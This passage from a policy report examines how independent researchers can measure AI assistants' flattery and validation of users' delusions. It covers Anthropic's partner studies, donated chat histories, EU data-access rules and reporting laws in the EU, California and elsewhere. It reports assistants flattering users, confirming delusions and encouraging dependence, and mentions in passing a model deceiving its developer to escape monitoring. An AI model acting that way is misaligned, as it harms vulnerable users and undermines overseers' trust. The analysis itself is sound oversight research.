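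- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness
- learning something about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organisation to a private activity, such as an unannounced product

The imagined attacker knows how the tool works, has all the published results, and can use public records, social media and the most capable AI models. Anthropic judged it possible but impractical for the attacker to also plant conversations that push a target into a small, revealing cluster, because the attacker would not know the timing of the sampling or the study's questions in advance.

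The Imperial team identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. It found only that it could link a cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the description still contained wording distinctive to that software. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm, since many unrelated people use the project. Besides raising the minimum cluster size, Anthropic plans to change how the tool writes descriptions and to try the Imperial team's method on future releases itself.

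The finding shows that distinctive phrases can survive several layers of paraphrasing. The audit is reassuring about these three sets of results, but it was short and used the company's own definition of harm. Other researchers had already recovered private details of invented medical chats from a local copy of the tool. The threat model also leaves out Anthropic's internal use of the tool and the security of its servers, so the audit provides no evidence about either.

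#### How independent the studies were

Anthropic picked the research partners, paid for the runs, kept the data and had the final say over which results to share with them. Its contracts allowed it to review the partners' work for only four things: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish whatever they found, including results that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

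A company could stretch two of those four rights. "Confidential information" might cover retention figures or the results of A/B tests, and a dispute over "accuracy" can easily become a dispute over interpretation. Anthropic asked for some corrections, which it says concerned descriptions of its tool's methods. It also released the exact results the groups received, so anyone can check whether the groups' conclusions follow from them.

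Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the results follow from the conversations. The groups chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but they relied on Anthropic for every number. A partner could reduce that reliance by writing a few hundred conversations with known answers, some flattering and some not, and asking the company to grade them in the same run. The error rate on that batch would not expose any real user's data.

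The programme is also too slow to give timely warning of a problem. It took about six months from the first partnerships to publication in August 2026, whereas the flattering GPT-4o update was live for only a few days. Anthropic found the work slow and expensive by its own standards. Repeated privacy reviews would have made it infeasible for partners to refine their questions on real data, as Anthropic's staff do. Anthropic has not yet decided how far it can expand the programme.

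### Public datasets and donated histories

Researchers can read the conversations in WildChat and similar public collections, so they can test a question, see where the grader goes wrong, and repeat one another's work. Anthropic's partners could make these checks on WildChat, but not on Claude conversations. But public collections contain little information about what happened to people afterwards, and their users differ from those of the main commercial assistants.

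With data donation, people download their own chat history and give it to a research team. This solves the linking problem because a donor can hand over a year of conversations. The team can also ask donors about their sleep, friendships or regrets, and then read what the assistant had told them. Donors can explicitly consent to the use of their health information, but the other people in their chats cannot.

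In the Rutgers University panel, 65,689 adults donated about 52 ChatGPT conversations each. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the panel resembled ChatGPT's users in general, that would be about 46 of its members. Researchers could read those people's conversations from the months before and after that week to see what changed, which none of Anthropic's partners could do.

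The real number is probably lower. Someone convinced that others are spying on them may not want to give their chats to a university, and donors can delete embarrassing conversations first. A downloaded history may also not show whether the user was in an A/B test. Pooled collections such as the AI Observatory's have the same weaknesses. Donated chats are therefore better for explaining how harm develops than for estimating how common it is.

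### Vetted access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. ChatGPT became the first AI assistant designated in its own right on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the designation rests on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly users. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. The only other services in that category are Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, so Claude is not in it.

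Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers publicly accessible data and is also open to researchers at non-profit organisations, but it is of little use when conversations are private. The second, described in Ohme and Seiling's *Finally, Access* (2026), lets "vetted" researchers request non-public data, such as logs of what people were shown. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern a systemic risk in the EU or the measures taken against it. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental well-being among these risks, so a study of delusion or dependence should qualify.

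OpenAI's European base is in Dublin, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on requests for ChatGPT data. The regulator's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) says researchers may request any type of data if they meet the conditions. That could include ratings, retention figures and A/B test results. A company can seek changes to a request only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal but may lead to stricter conditions.

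The regulator can also require researchers to work inside a secure system from which they cannot remove anything. That would suit linked histories, which are too revealing to publish but may be safe to analyse under supervision. Of these routes, only Article 40 could therefore let outsiders follow a large sample of ordinary users over time without the company's voluntary cooperation.

That is only a possibility so far, because it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much of ChatGPT's use involves no web search. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission decides otherwise, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT cites news sites but not on how it answers personal questions, such as whether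 to leave a husband.

The vetted route has also produced very little. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September that none had been approved. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for access. In Germany, applicants withdrew six of the eight applications that the national regulator had received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports.

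Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds. The law requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial, according to Bruns. Coimisiún na Meán says that vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues not covered by the application, and that a new research question requires a new application. A second team that wanted to check a finding about flattery would have to submit its own application.

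The regulator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to approve an application or explain why it can't, and it may extend that time. A team that applied in early January 2027 might wait until late April for a decision. If a company deleted conversations after 30 days, it would by then have none from before the application. The researchers would have to request conversations that took place after they applied, or use records that the company keeps longer.

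## Legal duties to report aggregate signs of harm

Researchers have to apply for a company's data and wait, but some laws require companies to report signs of harm themselves. An incident duty requires a company to report a single serious event, usually within days. A periodic duty requires it to publish statistics or assess its risks on a schedule, often once a year. Under a disclosure power, a company has to provide information only when a regulator demands it.

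Duties to report incidents suit events such as a chemical leak, which has a date, a place and known victims. A gradual rise in flattery or dependence has none of these. Most of the conversations involved are too mild to count as serious on their own. Deadlines usually run from the day the company discovers the incident, but a trend that develops over months has no such day. If a release doubles the rate of some harm, the company can be sure that the release accounts for half of the cases that follow without being able to identify which ones.

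### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A psychotic episode could count as serious harm to health, so a case could qualify even if nobody died. But somebody has to connect a particular person's illness to the assistant.

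Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. These duties have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. It gives developers 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

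The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks, which are harmful manipulation, mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, among large populations or powerful decision-makers. An assistant that flatters hundreds of millions of people certainly reaches a large population, but "strategic" describes a propaganda campaign better than a habit nobody planned. Whether a developer covers flattery in the report it gives the AI Office on each model would therefore depend on how broadly it reads the definition. If it left flattery out, the public might not find out, because developers have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only in some cases.

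The EU AI Act's strongest rule on signals from deployed systems is Article 72, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how those systems perform after release. High-risk uses include hiring, education and border control, but not advising people on whether to leave their partners.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by Cuatrecasas, another law firm. The package also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

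### Yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to gradual change because its main duty requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission counts effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among these risks. Companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must publish the assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, though they can remove confidential information.

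ChatGPT is one of 28 services in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Its duties start in January 2027, but commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT those duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) treats ChatGPT as a hybrid, partly because its persistent conversations resemble a platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function, but acknowledge that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, a precedent that favours the narrower reading.

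Even on the broad reading, the DSA does not require any particular statistic. OpenAI could write that it had identified emotional reliance as a risk and trained its models to discourage it, without giving a rate. The auditors could ask for the figures behind that statement, but OpenAI could remove them from the published version if they were confidential.

### California's three laws

California has an incident duty, a periodic duty and, from July 2027, a law that mentions flattery by name.

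The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but it does not cover deception of users.

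A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a mass-casualty weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an assistant's flattery led 60 people to seriously injure themselves over a year, the harm would not qualify, because the injuries would be separate events and none would involve the listed conduct. The state can share incident reports with legislators and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from its public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

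The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Operators must state how many times the chatbot referred someone to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The law defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that remembers its users could well be covered.

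The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but gives no guidance on which ones are suitable, according to the Daily Journal. A chatbot that refers anyone who mentions feeling hopeless will produce a higher count than one that refers only users who describe an explicit plan, though it may be safer. Readers can't calculate a referral rate because operators don't report how many users they have, and operators can't add the rate themselves because the report may contain only the listed items. A user whose chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on them may never mention suicide, and so would not be counted.

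#### The law that names flattery

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with them. The chatbot must also not encourage children to rely on it for emotional support, discourage them from taking breaks or suggest that they need to return often.

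Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must also assess its risks to children, including severe psychological harm, and summarise its evaluations. The operator keeps this assessment and doesn't have to file it. Outside auditors must check compliance by 2029 and then every two years. The operator must send an audit summary to the state's attorney general within 30 business days and post a high-level summary online within 90 days (CalMatters, 2026). After the first audit, an update needs a new audit before release if the operator's assessment shows an increased risk to children.

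Adults benefit only indirectly, because an operator can give all users the protections meant for children, including the limits on flattery, instead of determining their ages.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced more evidence from real use. The June text required the risk assessment to consider "empirical data from actual use", according to the analysis *SB 1119* (2026) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorney general would also have published an annual report on the audits. The June text defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The final text omits the annual report and the definition, and its risk assessment rules do not mention data from use. An operator could therefore satisfy those rules with pre-release tests, the kind that failed to stop the GPT-4o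 update.

### New York, federal orders and other countries

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must remind users that they are not talking to a human, but they don't have to report anything. The state's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like Senate Bill 53, it concerns catastrophic harm.

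No US federal law requires AI companies to report regularly on flattery or dependence, but the FTC can demand information. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they made money from engagement and how they measured and monitored negative effects before and after release. The answers could include a company's internal rates of sycophancy. The public may wait a long time for them, since the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

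Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. As passed, it covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share generated content with each other. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Telling an adult that their poor business plan is brilliant is not illegal, so the extension would not bring most flattery under the Act. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from services the Act covers.

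Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require online services to explain how they meet the government's safety expectations. In October 2025 it sent notices to the companies behind four companion services (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI), asking how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. It could send similar notices asking about users' dependence on these services.

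Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went furthest on dependence. Providers of human-like AI services would have to recognise users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. They would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A provider would have to file a safety assessment when it launched a service, changed it significantly, or reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover how long people used the service and how the provider identified high-risk users. What providers must file depends on the final wording of the rules.

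### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | How often | Public? | Would it capture user-pleasing manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident; under the code, also a new model | AI Office | Each time | Mostly not | Only serious harm linked to the model, or a broad reading of "harmful manipulation" |
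| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incident | National authorities | Each time, from December 2027 at the earliest | No | Rarely, since general assistants are usually outside it |
| EU DSA | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT | Yearly deadline or a critical new feature | Commission and national regulator | At least yearly | Yes, with cuts | Possibly, if the chat function counts, but with no set statistic |
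| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Each time | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Yearly deadline | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Yes | No, only crisis referrals |
| California SB 1119 | Operators that admit children | Completed audit | Attorney general | First audit by 2029, then every two years | High-level summary | Partly, for children, but with no rate |
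| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | State authorities | Each time, from January 2027 | No | No |
| FTC orders | Companies the FTC picks | An order | FTC | When asked | Only if the FTC publishes findings | If the FTC asks |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services it covers | A demand from Ofcom | Ofcom | When asked | Usually not | Rarely |
| Australian notices | Services that receive one | A notice | eSafety Commissioner | Once or periodically | Often in summary | If the notice covers it |
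| China's 2025 draft | Providers of human-like services | Launch, major change or size | Provincial regulator | Each time | No | Partly, through signs of dependence |

### One release under each law

Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations a day, some of them with children. After a release, the company finds through internal analysis that severe validation of delusions has doubled, from 0.05% of conversations (5,000 a day) to 0.10% (10,000 a day). The company knows of no death, and nobody has told it of any other serious injury. For the table, also suppose that the assistant counts as a companion chatbot in California and, for the DSA, that it is ChatGPT.

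| Law | Release in December 2026 | Same release in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No incident report; an updated model report if the company treats the change as a systemic risk | The same |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company offers the assistant for a listed use |
| EU DSA | Nothing at once; the first risk assessment is due in January | The next yearly assessment should cover it, if the chat function counts |
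| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing |
| California SB 243 | December's crisis referrals, in the 2027 report | December's crisis referrals, in the 2028 report |
| California SB 1119 | Nothing | Nothing at once; the company keeps its assessment of risks to children |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| FTC, UK and Australian demands | Nothing unless asked | Nothing unless asked |
| China's 2025 draft, if adopted unchanged | A safety assessment if the release significantly changes a human-like service | The same |

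No law on the list clearly requires the company to tell anyone promptly that the rate has doubled. Suppose a user's sister writes to the company to say that he went into a psychiatric hospital after weeks of conversations in which the assistant confirmed his delusions. If the company accepts that its model was involved, it has 15 days under the code of practice to report his case to the AI Office, but it still doesn't have to file a separate incident report about the extra 5,000 conversations a day.

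Rules that require an assessment before release would help only if the company's tests detected the problem. A yearly assessment under the DSA might not reach the public until more than a year after a release, long after the company had replaced the model.

### Whether companies should have to report rates

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to the 5,000 extra conversations a day. The company already has the figure, and a regulator that doesn't know it exists may never ask for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily published such rates, but they chose when to publish and which definitions to use, and either can stop if the rates get worse. Treating the problem as serious also has political support. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 state attorneys general wrote to several AI developers that sycophantic and delusional outputs are "dark patterns",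 designs that undermine people's autonomy.

The EU already requires medical device manufacturers to report some trends. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, they must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Manufacturers set out in advance how they will detect such an increase. A similar rule for AI assistants would cover the doubling in the example without anyone having to prove what happened to a particular user.

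#### The incentive not to look

A duty to report known signs of harm gives companies a reason not to look for them. A company that ran a study like Anthropic's would have to report 0.076% and would look worse than competitors that had never measured delusions and so had nothing to report. Plaintiffs' lawyers could also use the figure against the company.

The remedy is to require companies to measure as well as report. A company would need to grade about 47,000 conversations from before the release and 47,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.05% to 0.10%, according to the sample size formula used for A/B tests. Grader errors and repeat users would raise that number, but a large company could afford the grading. Start-ups would find it harder, and the American Innovators Network, an industry group, made a related complaint that Senate Bill 1119 would impose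 disproportionate costs on them. Exempting companies below a certain size would solve much of this problem, but it would also exempt small companion apps that might be among the worst offenders.

#### Classifiers that cannot be compared

Two companies with the same rate of harm can report very different figures. Suppose the true rate at both doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, and each company's classifier catches 90% of real cases, but company A's wrongly flags 0.01% of other conversations and company B's wrongly flags 0.1%.

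| | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.055% | 0.100% | 82% | 0.045 |
| Company B | 0.145% | 0.190% | 31% | 0.045 |

Company B looks 2.6 times as bad as company A before the release, and its proportional increase looks much smaller. Ranking companies by raw rates would therefore mislead, and so would requiring a report whenever the flagged rate rose by half. The rise in percentage points is the same for both companies because the false alarms cancel out. This measure is comparable only if each classifier's false alarm rate stays constant and both classifiers catch the same share of real cases.

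A regulator could test every company's classifier on the same labelled conversations, keeping some secret so that nobody could tune a classifier to them. This would reveal large differences in how many real cases each one catches. It would be less useful for measuring false alarms, since a rate as low as 0.01% takes a very large number of ordinary conversations to measure. The conversations would also need careful labelling, because people disagree about when reassurance becomes flattery. Confirming a delusion is easier to define than undue praise, so it would make a better first subject for a reporting duty.

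#### Privacy and free speech

Publishing that 0.10% of conversations contain severe validation of delusions identifies nobody, but measuring that rate intrudes on privacy because a model has to examine people's conversations for signs of mental illness. China's draft would be more intrusive, because a provider that has to intervene must assess each user. A company that only has to report a rate would need to examine only a random sample of conversations. It could delete the label on each conversation after an auditor had checked it, and would never need to attach the label to an account.

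In the United States, a reporting law would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A rate of confirmed delusions looks more like a factual safety disclosure, but a company could argue that deciding what counts as excessive flattery means taking a position on a contested question. Filing the figures confidentially with a regulator would reduce the legal risk but might not remove the constitutional objection.

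A narrow duty would avoid the worst of these problems. It would require large companies to grade a random sample of conversations before and after each major release, using a method they had filed in advance, and to tell a regulator within a month if severe cases had risen significantly. The regulator would still not know how many people had been harmed, but it would know which release to investigate and what records to demand.
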